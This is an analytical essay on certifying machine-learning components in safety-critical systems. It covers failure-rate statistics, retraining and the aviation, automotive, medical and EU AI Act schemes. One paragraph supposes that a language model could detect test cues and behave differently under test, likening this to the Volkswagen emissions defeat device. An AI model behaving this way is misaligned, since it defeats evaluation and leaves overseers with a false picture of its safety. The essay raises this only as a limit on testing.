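The shortage of data probably explains why the disagreement centres on systematic failures and has lasted. The texts each industry inherited, trade and the equipment itself seem to better explain which approach each industry took. This judgement is based on a handful of standards, several of which descend from IEC 61508 and so aren't independent cases. Better data would probably narrow the differences over software levels and techniques, but an airliner and a factory press would still have different limits and different people checking them.

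## What changes when the software is learned from data?

The standards compared so far assume that people wrote the program, but a machine-learning component gets its behaviour from examples. Suppose the owner of the factory press mounts a camera above it, with software that decides once a second whether a worker's hand is in the way. Nobody can write rules that recognise a hand in every glove, position and light, so developers collect thousands of pictures, label each one "hand" or "no hand", and run a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts numbers called weights inside a neural network until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

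Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats the component as the trained network plus the hardware and software that run it, prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Once the weights are frozen after training, the network always gives the same answer for the same picture. Its mistakes are therefore systematic failures, like those of the oven with the clock fault. Pai still gives the network a probability of failure, because nobody knows which picture will come next.

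### What the usual evidence still shows

DO-178C calls for developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network has no separate lines of code for a requirement such as "detect a hand", and Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to tell which weights serve which function. They still found a way to meet every Level D objective, by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements for programmers to turn into code. This works because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. At Level C and above, reviewers have to check those requirements for accuracy and consistency, which nobody can do by reading weights. Developers can trace a requirement about gloves to training pictures of gloved hands, but this shows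 only that they considered gloves, not that the network can detect gloved hands.

Code review remains useful for the program that runs the network. The program mostly multiplies and adds, so a reviewer can check it thoroughly. Mistakes there can be serious. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) mentions a coding error that produced an invalid number and caused uncontrolled acceleration. But even a review that finds no mistakes can't show whether the network detects hands, only that the computer does the arithmetic correctly.

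Structural coverage is even less informative. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input executed all of a network's code. MC/DC is trivial to apply to some types of neuron (the network's basic computing unit) and intractable for others, according to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that tests activate, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs activate nearly all of them.

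*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment in which a version of MC/DC adapted to neurons did no better. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 pictures each, those with higher coverage tended to contain fewer pictures altered to fool the network (correlation -0.54). The experiment used a single network, but it gives no reason to think that high coverage means the tests will find mistakes.

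Checking a network against a specification can work very well when the specification is complete. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied simplified versions of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The system looks up its advice, such as "do not climb", in a table that is too large for current avionics. They trained networks to reproduce the table, checked every entry, and stored the correct answer in a small lookup table wherever a network was wrong. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97 per cent of entries right. The networks and lookup table together were more than ten times smaller than the original table for vertical advice, and almost a thousand times smaller for horizontal advice.

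Machine learning developers normally keep test data separate from training data. With this method, they train and test the network on the same table entries because they want it to memorise the table. The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table, and real aircraft will often encounter others that fall between them. It also depends on the table being right, since software can meet flawed requirements, as the 737 MAX's apparently did.

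No table lists the correct answer for every picture that might show a hand. If anyone could write one, nobody would need to train a network. Mathematical proof has the same difficulty because it would need a formal definition of a hand. Levy and Perl (2026) add in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact proofs become impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons.

### An error rate that people can measure

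Learned components are easier to assess in one respect, because they make mistakes often enough to count. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a component that may miss no more than 0.2 per cent of stop signs. Testers show it 100,000 representative pictures of German streets with stop signs. If it misses the sign in fewer than 149 of them, they can claim with 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets the target.

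Developers can use the same kind of test to find out which of two training methods produces fewer errors. Nobody has managed a comparable test of Level A against Level B. But when a system has known dangerous errors, an assessor cannot rely on the argument that it is free of faults and needs a failure rate, which is not the same as the error rate.

### From an error rate to a failure rate

Suppose the press's camera may cause no more than 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for a continuous function at SIL 3. Assume that it makes one independent decision per second, that every error is dangerous, and that the test pictures are representative of those in use.

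*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) derives the acceptable error probability per decision by dividing the hourly limit by the number of decisions per hour. With a limit of 10^-7 per hour and 3,600 decisions per hour, that is about 2.8 × 10^-11. Applying the 3/t formula to decisions instead of hours, the developers need about 1.1 × 10^11 error-free test cases for 95 per cent confidence. At one case per second, that takes 30 million hours, the same testing time the formula gives for the hourly limit, and somebody has to know the right answer in every case. A camera that made one error per 1,000 decisions would make 3.6 errors an hour, 36 million times the limit.

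Many errors are harmless. When the camera reports a hand that isn't there, the press stops and the firm loses a little time. If only one error in 1,000 is dangerous, the acceptable error probability rises to 2.8 × 10^-8, and 1.1 × 10^8 error-free cases are enough.

It is difficult to establish what share of errors is dangerous. For the camera that makes one error per 1,000 decisions, the dangerous share would have to be below 2.8 × 10^-8. To show this by counting, engineers would have to examine about 1.1 × 10^8 errors and find none dangerous. The camera would need 1.1 × 10^11 decisions to make that many errors, as many as it would take to test for dangerous errors directly. The developers can reduce testing only if they can show in some other way that most errors are harmless, for example because an independent mechanical guard keeps hands out of the press.

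The danger of an error can also depend on the errors before and after it. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate, then levelled off at a detection rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *The missing link* (2021) describes a car that misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several frames, misjudges its speed, and then makes a dangerous left turn. A component that makes fewer errors can therefore be more dangerous than one that makes more, if its errors occur close together.

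Logs of real use often lack the detail needed to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Salako and Muhammad want records for self-driving cars that distinguish false alarms from misses and count each decision once, however many camera frames went into it. Even then, it may be unclear whether a decision was correct. If a safety monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened had it not braked, so engineers have to simulate it.

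### Errors that come together

The camera's decisions would not be independent either. If the network can't recognise a hand in a green glove, it may miss the hand in every picture until the worker pulls it out. Counting each picture as a separate test would therefore overestimate the evidence. At 30 pictures a second, a camera takes 1.1 × 10^11 pictures in a million hours, which is a thirtieth of the time required. But it records no more kinds of glove than a slower camera would in the same time.

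Pai's work shows how much the assumption of independence matters. It derives a performance target for a network from a system safety requirement, using a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The steps are:

1. The safety assessment classes a missing warning as minor, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour. An earlier analysis allocated 4 × 10^-4 per flight to missed signs. Pai uses half of that, 2 × 10^-4, because an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average.
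2. The system takes twelve pictures as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.
3. If the network misses each picture independently with probability p, the chance of missing the sign is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12−i), where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures from twelve. This stays within 2 × 10^-4 as long as p is no more than about 0.124.

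Pai rounds the limit down to 0.1, so a network that misses one picture in ten would be good enough. The table applies step 2 to three invented networks that each miss one picture in ten on average.

| How the misses occur | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 10% of pictures | 5 × 10^-5 | A quarter of it |
| In 90% of pictures on one approach in 100 (low sun, say), and in 9.2% on the others | 10^-2 | 50 times too high |
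| In all twelve pictures or none | 10^-1 | 500 times too high |

Pai acknowledges that successive pictures are not independent, but defends assuming independence when writing requirements, though not when verifying them. Engineers would have to test the finished component on realistic sequences. That is reasonable, but Pai also argues that a component verified to meet the requirements will meet the safety objective. The table shows that meeting the per-picture limit isn't enough. The aircraft's safety depends on the requirement for the whole sign, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that a component meets it takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign.

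Pai estimates that testers need 26,393 independent pictures to check the network's average miss rate, but twelve pictures of the same sign are not independent. Pai has not validated the method empirically, and the requirements don't cover false alarms. The safety objective is also easy, because the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway.

Adding a second network raises the problem that Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs, which is that their failures are correlated. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates that even with two only weakly correlated networks, showing better-than-human performance would take between 1.5 × 10^10 and 2.3 × 10^14 frames. In the paper's experiments on simple classification tasks, the correlations were at least ten times higher than this calculation assumes.

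Researchers can measure the dependence between failures rather than assume there is none. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports tests of AI agents on many separate missions. Across 19 combinations of agent and test condition, a failure on one mission had almost no correlation with a failure on the next (0.055 at most), and the confidence intervals were at most about 7 per cent too narrow. But separate missions are more like separate approaches to a sign than successive pictures of the same sign.

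### When use differs from the tests

The last assumption was that the test pictures represent those the camera sees in use. Suppose the developers tested the press's camera only in normal lighting, but the factory runs on emergency lights for one hour in every 1,000. If the camera fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours in that light, this adds an average of 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour of operation, ten times the limit, however good the other results are.

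Even with conventional software, safety evidence from one use can be misleading in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in the KC-46 military tanker was enough evidence for the 737 MAX, where the subsystem differed in important ways. With a learned component, a change in the weather alone might make the old evidence misleading.

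Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with networks that detect cars in data from lidar, a laser-based sensor. The system accepts a detection only if a measure of its uncertainty is below a threshold. Patel and Jung chose each threshold so that the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones stayed within a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, and then used the same threshold in another, such as rain.

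The results depended on what the study counted as an independent observation. Frames from one recording resemble each other, so the sound choice was to count whole recordings, but neither of the two public datasets had enough of them to show that the system met any limit. When the study counted frames instead, the limit did not hold in some tests after a move to greater distances, to rain, or to a different dataset and detector. Where the threshold still worked after such a move, it rejected most of the correct detections, so the vehicle's planning software would not receive those cars.

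Developers would have missed the problem if they had watched only a standard score for how well the uncertainty measure separates correct detections from wrong ones, because that score did not fall in rain. Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for another condition only after a test in that second condition.

Other researchers try to detect the change while the system is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for self-driving vehicles that follow a lead vehicle closely. A network trained on German traffic signs reads the speed limit. The monitor measures how far each picture is from the training data and flags the picture as unfamiliar if, in any of three colour channels, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent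 of the time. A second model combines the warning with the vehicle's speed and distance, and can switch the vehicle to a simpler form of cruise control.

The study tested the monitor only in simulation, and looked more at its potential to improve safety than at whether it runs fast enough. If the statistical test works as intended, at least one ordinary sign in a hundred will trigger a false alarm, which is somewhat inconvenient but safe. The more serious limitation is that the monitor detects unfamiliar signs rather than errors, and a network can read an odd-looking sign correctly or a normal-looking one wrongly. To work out a failure rate for the whole system, engineers would need to know what share of the network's dangerous errors the monitor catches.

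### What retraining does to the record

When programmers repair handwritten software, they usually change a few lines, and they can often show which functions those lines don't affect. To fix the press's camera, developers would add pictures of green gloves and train the network again. Training can change any of the weights, so the new network may recognise green gloves but miss something the old one detected. Nobody can trace the weights to functions, so developers can't show by inspection that the other behaviour is unchanged. Bishop's repair model assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, an assumption that is even harder to defend for retraining than for ordinary repairs.

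Retraining also restarts the count of failure-free hours, as a repair does. Even if 10,000 presses ran non-stop, a network retrained every month would never reach the 30 million failure-free hours it needs.

If the manufacturer left the network alone, however, the camera would go on missing green gloves, and its error rate could rise as the factory changed its lighting or equipment. The manufacturer therefore has to choose between keeping a component with a longer operating record and updating it for current conditions.

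Statistical methods can carry some evidence over from one version to the next. Salako and Muhammad cite work that uses safe operation before a change to support claims about the software after it, assuming the change is an improvement. For a retrained network, that assumption itself needs evidence. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same test images and list every case in which the new one does worse. This is a good way to catch common mistakes, but it is very unlikely to reveal a new mistake that occurs once in ten million hours. The test set also becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose between versions, because they tend to pick versions that happen to suit it.

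### Models without a fixed job

The camera has a single job, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, might draft a letter, summarise medical notes or write the software for a press. A failure rate requires an operational profile and a definition of a dangerous failure, and a general-purpose model has neither until somebody decides what to use it for.

Khlaaf concludes that some models have too many possible applications for their risk to be evaluated in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions in which a model is meant to work, and to assess the risk of each intended use separately.

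Khlaaf also objects to measuring the safety of software or learned models as if they failed at random like hardware, because such measurements don't expose the design problems behind the failures. Pai treats a network's errors as random, but for a component with one task, a known number of signs per flight and a clear definition of a miss. Khlaaf's objection is stronger for a general-purpose model, which has none of these.

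Limiting a model to one use solves only part of the problem. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that testers therefore can't confirm behaviour by repeating a test, as they can with conventional software. They would have to estimate how often each input leads to a bad answer.

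Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. They propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. Testers would then make many small random changes to sample inputs and calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate.

On small collision-avoidance networks, estimates from this method came within 1 per cent of the exact values. That is encouraging for measuring common failures, but is only weak evidence of accuracy at one failure in a billion. The method also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl admit that this isn't always true, for example when language models are tested with typing errors. Even an accurate estimate would describe only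 the model, not the system around it. Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmark scores, including those of large general-purpose models, are necessary for responsible design but can't establish that a system is safe.

The statistics also assume that software responds to a test in the same way as to real use. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption with conventional software that recognised official emissions tests and fully activated its diesel cars' pollution controls only then. A language model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because its input may contain clues that it is being tested, such as invented names or a question worded like an exam. Nobody could rule this out by reading the weights. If a model did behave this way, a million tests without a failure would put an upper limit only on its failure rate under test, and more tests of the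 same kind would not show how often it fails in use.

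## What do certification schemes for AI ask for instead of a failure rate?

Developers can count how often a network misreads a picture, but they rarely know enough to turn that count into a failure rate for the machine that uses it, so regulators usually have to decide without one. Most of the rules and drafts that several bodies have written for machine-learning components call for evidence about the training data, test results and a plan for monitoring the component after release. None sets a maximum failure rate for the component itself, though some make developers choose their own limits.

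### Aviation keeps networks out of the top levels

EASA develops its approach in concept papers, which guide applicants but don't bind them. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a person or act alongside one. In it, EASA said it would initially accept a machine-learning component only if nothing in it needed Level A or B, the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment. EASA set this limit because there was little operating experience with the guidance, and nobody had yet worked out how applicants could comply with some objectives at the highest levels. It planned to revisit the limit later. Engineers can normally give part of a system a lower level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA ruled this out inside a machine-learning component.

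The limit also makes statistical sense, though EASA may have had other reasons for it. Level C corresponds to major failure conditions, which may occur at up to 10^-5 per flight hour, and Level D to minor ones, at up to 10^-3. By the 3/t formula, showing those rates with 95 per cent confidence takes 300,000 and 3,000 failure-free hours respectively. A hundred copies running continuously could log 300,000 hours in about four months, but showing a rate of 10^-9 would take three billion hours. EASA's limit therefore roughly restricts approval to networks whose dangerous failure rates a developer could measure, as long as the test inputs resemble real flights and nobody retrains the network during the test.

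Existing standards such as DO-178 assume that requirements drive development, while in machine learning the data do. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) gives this as the reason EASA needed a new framework. The central part of that framework is "learning assurance", a set of objectives for choosing and labelling data and for training and testing the model, much as DO-178C has objectives for writing and testing code.

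If the aircraft's safety assessment needs a probability for a network's failures, EASA expects developers to estimate it cautiously from the measured errors. Suppose the press's camera misses a hand in one training picture in 1,000, and its developers can show that the error rate on new pictures is at most two in 1,000 higher, a difference engineers call the generalisation gap. The developers would plan for three misses in 1,000, then adjust that figure for later processing, such as a rule that stops the press if any of the last five pictures showed a hand.

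EASA warns that such error rates are averages, and it asks developers to look for conditions in which errors cluster, then restrict the system's use or change its design. It also asks engineers who rely on two components to check that their errors are uncorrelated. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students would have failed this check because their errors were correlated. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more investigation.

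The concept paper requires engineers to reduce aleatory uncertainty, such as sensor noise and wrong labels, and to assess its effect on the whole system. Developers address epistemic uncertainty, such as gaps in the training data, through the learning assurance objectives. The paper therefore relies on process evidence for the danger that a test score is least able to reveal, a condition the network never saw. DO-178C treats design mistakes the same way. The theory in both cases is that disciplined work makes hidden mistakes rare, but nobody has measured how rare.

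EASA also expects developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is supposed to work. According to Stefani (2026), who studies networks for collision avoidance, applicants must show that they have covered this domain completely. A developer could check every entry in the collision-avoidance table, but a camera's domain is harder to cover. If the developers describe the factory by six properties, such as lighting and hand position, and divide each into ten ranges, they have a million combinations to cover. Even covering all of them would miss green gloves if glove colour was not one of the six, because coverage is complete only for the properties the developers listed.

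The component should also detect inputs from outside its domain and switch to a safe fallback. EASA accepts that detecting them is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. Once the component is in service, the applicant has to record data that show whether the design assumptions still hold.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. The agency had not yet responded to the comments in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. A second proposal is meant to apply them to individual parts of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence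 for Aviation is now open*. The EASA terms of reference for the whole task include the rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air taxis and aerodromes.

In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit rules; and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The last addition is a large step, since Pai's warning system could tolerate a missed sign mainly because the pilot was supposed to see it too. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

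Other aviation bodies are further behind or follow EASA. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has consulted on a special condition, an extra requirement for unusual technology. Its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers applicants to EASA's first concept paper. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from November 2025, lists their working group among EASA's partners. The drafts focus on networks that do not change after training, and leave the code that runs them largely to existing standards such as DO-178C.

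The FAA published a roadmap in 2024 but has no detailed rules of this kind. In the roadmap, it separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and it recommends starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in July 2026 that both regulators were adapting existing safety principles to AI instead of replacing them.

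### Cars rely more on arguments

A car can injure someone even when nothing in it is broken and its software does what the designers intended, for example because its camera can't see a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this problem, which the car industry calls the safety of the intended functionality. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design or restrict the car's use, and then search for dangerous conditions they missed.

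ISO 21448 leaves the numbers to the manufacturer, who has to state how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much testing would support the claim. If a manufacturer chose a limit of one harmful event per million hours, for example, it would need three million hours of driving without a harmful event, or about 150 million kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour, to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit. Manufacturers can simulate much of this driving, but then they have to show that the simulator produces the conditions that matter.

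ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers set safety requirements for the component, manage its data throughout its life, analyse how it could go wrong and monitor it after release. They must then use the results to argue that the component meets its requirements. Like ISO 21448, the specification sets no common failure rate.

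UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. The developer of a driverless car writes a safety case for the whole product, and UL 4600 lists many topics that the case must either address or justify leaving out. An independent assessor checks the case. The developer must also choose measurable indicators linked to the claims in the case. If the case assumes that the car brakes for cyclists, an indicator might count how often it brakes late, so that engineers notice when the assumption starts to fail. UL 4600 doesn't require a test course or set a pass mark for driving skill.

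These documents are only as good as the arguments in them and the assessors who read them. But they require developers to explain why a test is relevant, which matters more for a learned component than for ordinary code because a learned component has no complete specification to test against.

### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new review to make a significant change to an approved device, but a law passed in December 2022 lets it include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. The FDA finished its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

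Suppose a device marks possible fractures on X-rays. In the plan, the manufacturer first lists the changes it wants to make, such as retraining the network on images from a new brand of scanner. It then describes how it will collect the data, retrain the network, test the result and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release a new version without applying again, but only if that version passes the agreed tests.

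The pass mark is a number that measures one device's performance on a test. A plan might require the new network to find at least 95 per cent of fractures. With 1,000 X-rays of confirmed fractures, a measured 95 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the test would catch a large decline but could easily miss a small one. It would almost certainly miss a new mistake that affects one patient in 100,000. The plan replaces the operating record lost in retraining with a new test, which is sensible if a doctor also looks at every X-ray but would be a poor choice for the tailplane program.

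### The EU AI Act: thresholds of the developer's choosing

The EU AI Act applies across sectors. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring and law enforcement and some in which AI is a safety component of a product. Providers of AI systems for these uses must manage risks, govern their data, keep documentation and logs, arrange human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

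The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose, and Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act therefore requires a number but doesn't limit how lenient the provider can make it. Levy and Perl object that the Act never specifies what risk is acceptable or what the documentation it requires has to prove. Many providers also assess their own compliance, which legal scholars cited by Levy and Perl see as a central weakness.

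The high-risk duties don't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules take them into account. NPA 2025-07 is a response to this, according to EASA's web page for the proposal.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay was partly due to late harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were originally supposed to deliver by April 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, so the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy in practice will largely depend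 on these standards. The first to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, which is a matter of process.

### General-purpose models: thresholds for capability

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have adopted a different kind of threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets thresholds for what a model could do, such as help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. If tests suggest that a model has reached one, the company must have stronger safeguards in place. These thresholds are mostly descriptions, with no failure probability. The EU AI Act does use a number, 10^25 computing operations in training, but only to identify models that it presumes pose systemic risk and whose developers therefore have additional duties.

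A capability threshold determines when a company needs safeguards, but the company still has to show that they work. Some companies have moved towards arguing this in writing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a new version based partly on risk reports. Such reports can serve as safety cases if they include the reasoning as well as the evidence, but the company sets its own policy, and outsiders have less power over the company than EASA has over an aircraft manufacturer.

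### Are the schemes dividing as the older standards did?

| Scheme | Main evidence | Is a number set? | Why the evidence should mean safety | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept papers and NPA 2025-07 | Data coverage, learning objectives, measured performance, monitoring | No general one; limits come from the aircraft's safety assessment | Disciplined development and good data leave few hidden gaps | Guidance and a proposal; final rules pending |
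| ARP6983/ED-324 (aircraft) | Process for data, training and verification | No | Same as EASA's | Not yet an accepted means of compliance |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | Search for dangerous conditions, then validation | The manufacturer chooses | A thorough search leaves little unknown danger | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Data management, safety analysis, an argument | The manufacturer chooses | A sound argument connects tests to requirements | Published 2024 |
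| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Safety case, indicators, independent assessment | The developer chooses indicators | A sound argument, corrected when its assumptions fail | Third edition, 2023 |
| FDA change control plans | Agreed changes, tests and release procedure | Per device, for test performance | An update that passes agreed tests is as safe as the version it replaces | Final guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, documentation, declared accuracy | The provider chooses | Careful management lowers risk | In force; duties start 2027 and 2028 |
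| Developers' frameworks for general-purpose models | Capability tests and safeguards | Rarely | Safeguards match what the model can do | Company policies |

Certification schemes for AI are dividing along similar lines to the older software standards, mainly because each industry has extended the texts it already had. EASA has kept assurance levels, objectives and a separate safety assessment, so an engineer who knows DO-178C will recognise most of its framework. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, and the FDA still reviews applications device by device. The AI Act is closest to the theory that rigour lowers risk, although it has one broad high-risk category, whereas IEC 61508 has four levels.

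DO-178C depends on complete safety requirements, which nobody can write for a task like recognising a hand. EASA has had to use data coverage and measured performance instead, which are closer to statistics than anything in DO-178C. In the car industry, ISO 26262 combines a safety case with tables of recommended methods. No comparably settled table exists yet for machine learning, so the safety case has to rely more on its argument.

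Machine learning tests the idea that better data would bring standards together. All these industries can easily count errors, yet they haven't agreed on a common target or even a common method for setting one. An error count isn't a failure rate, so this doesn't refute the idea, but it does suggest that more test scores of the present kind won't do much to resolve their differences.

### A proposal to certify against a number

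Levy and Perl propose a two-stage scheme. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, that the system should withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. Testers then estimate the system's failure probability and certify the system only if an upper limit on the estimate is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test, and a failed repeat invalidates the certificate. After a significant update, the new version has to pass the same test. Testers don't need access to the weights, which helps when a company keeps its model secret.

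The second stage works as follows:

1. Testers draw pictures from the conditions of use and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. They make many slightly disturbed copies of each picture and record how confident the network is in its most likely wrong answer.
3. They fit a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the point at which the wrong answer would win.
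4. They average the results over all the pictures and use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to put an upper limit on the average.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with automatic emergency braking in a car, and suggest dividing δ between different conditions according to how common they are. If the limit were 10^-9, for instance, a regulator could give a third of it each to sensor noise, which is always present, to glare, present for 5 per cent of the time, and to lens scratches, present for 1 per cent. The permitted failure rates in those conditions would then be about 3 × 10^-10, 7 × 10^-9 and 3 × 10^-8. This is a useful exercise because it makes the regulator decide how much danger to allow in each condition. (A condition that nobody lists, such as a factory's emergency lighting, gets no share and no test.)

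Levy and Perl rely heavily on aviation to argue that such certification is feasible. They say that a system-level guideline, ARP4754, requires critical functions such as flight control to fail no more than 10^-9 times per hour, and that DO-178's assurances derive from this requirement. They take this as proof that verifiable numerical limits are possible for highly complex systems.

DO-178C doesn't support this. The limit applies to the aircraft's failure condition, and a software level implies no failure rate, so Level A developers don't and couldn't measure their program against 10^-9. Aviation shows that regulators can set a number and get engineers to design whole systems to meet it, but not that anyone can verify software against that number before approval. Levy and Perl also state that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of software developed under DO-178. Their source is a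 2011 paper by Rushby, published seven years before the first 737 MAX crash.

The scheme also has problems at a failure probability of 10^-9. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample in advance, but they don't give the result. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most δ, the standard form of the inequality requires ln(100)/(2δ²) pictures, even if the estimated probability is zero. For δ = 10^-9 that is about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million a second. They concede that the inequality is conservative. A formula designed for rare events would require about 4.6 × 10^9 pictures, which a laboratory could process if it could get that many independent and representative ones.

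The normal curve in the third step makes very small probabilities seem measurable. A probability of 10^-9 lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, while the most extreme of 1,000 disturbed copies will typically lie a little over three away. The estimate therefore depends on a part of the curve where the testers have no observations. Suppose one angle of glare, which turns up in one copy in 10,000, always makes the network fail. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The scores could then fit a normal curve very well and give an estimate of 10^-9, when the true probability is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can falsely certify a system if sampling misses a narrow weakness.

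A more basic limitation is that the test starts only from pictures the network gets right, so it measures how stable those correct answers are. If the press's camera misses every green glove even in a perfect picture, those pictures never enter the calculation. The braking example also mixes units, comparing a limit of 10^-9 per operating hour with a probability per disturbed picture. If the system makes one decision a second and every error is dangerous, an error probability of 10^-9 per decision amounts to 3.6 × 10^-6 per hour, which is 3,600 times the limit.

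For common failures, the method looks much better. In one test, which gave a language model text with random typing errors, the scores didn't follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The two estimates, 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept without measured results, and say a full validation would need a real deployed system and an independently established threshold.

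### Is a limit worth setting if nobody can verify it?

Concorde's regulators chose their number partly by assuming a hundred failure conditions, yet engineers have found it useful ever since. Levy and Perl make a similar case for AI by comparing δ to a speed limit. Drivers who obey the limit still have accidents, which society has implicitly accepted. Setting δ would make the same kind of choice explicit. Without a limit, developers make it privately when they decide a model is good enough to release. Levy and Perl think regulators should set the limit after public debate, since engineers can't derive it from the system.

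A limit also makes it easier to reject a bad system, which takes much less evidence than accepting a good one. Suppose the press's camera has a limit of 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, and 1,000 presses test it for a week with their blades disabled, a total of 168,000 hours. If the camera met the limit, the chance of a dangerous failure in that time would be about 1.7 per cent. One such failure would therefore be good grounds for refusing approval, but a week without any would be only weak evidence that the camera met the limit.

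Khlaaf objects to measuring software as if it failed at random, calling this technically infeasible. A system can also do harm while meeting its specification, so Khlaaf wants analysts to begin with the harm. For a self-driving car, an ordinary requirement is to take the correct lane for a turn, while a safety requirement would be never to cross a lane boundary if that forces other road users to brake or swerve hard.

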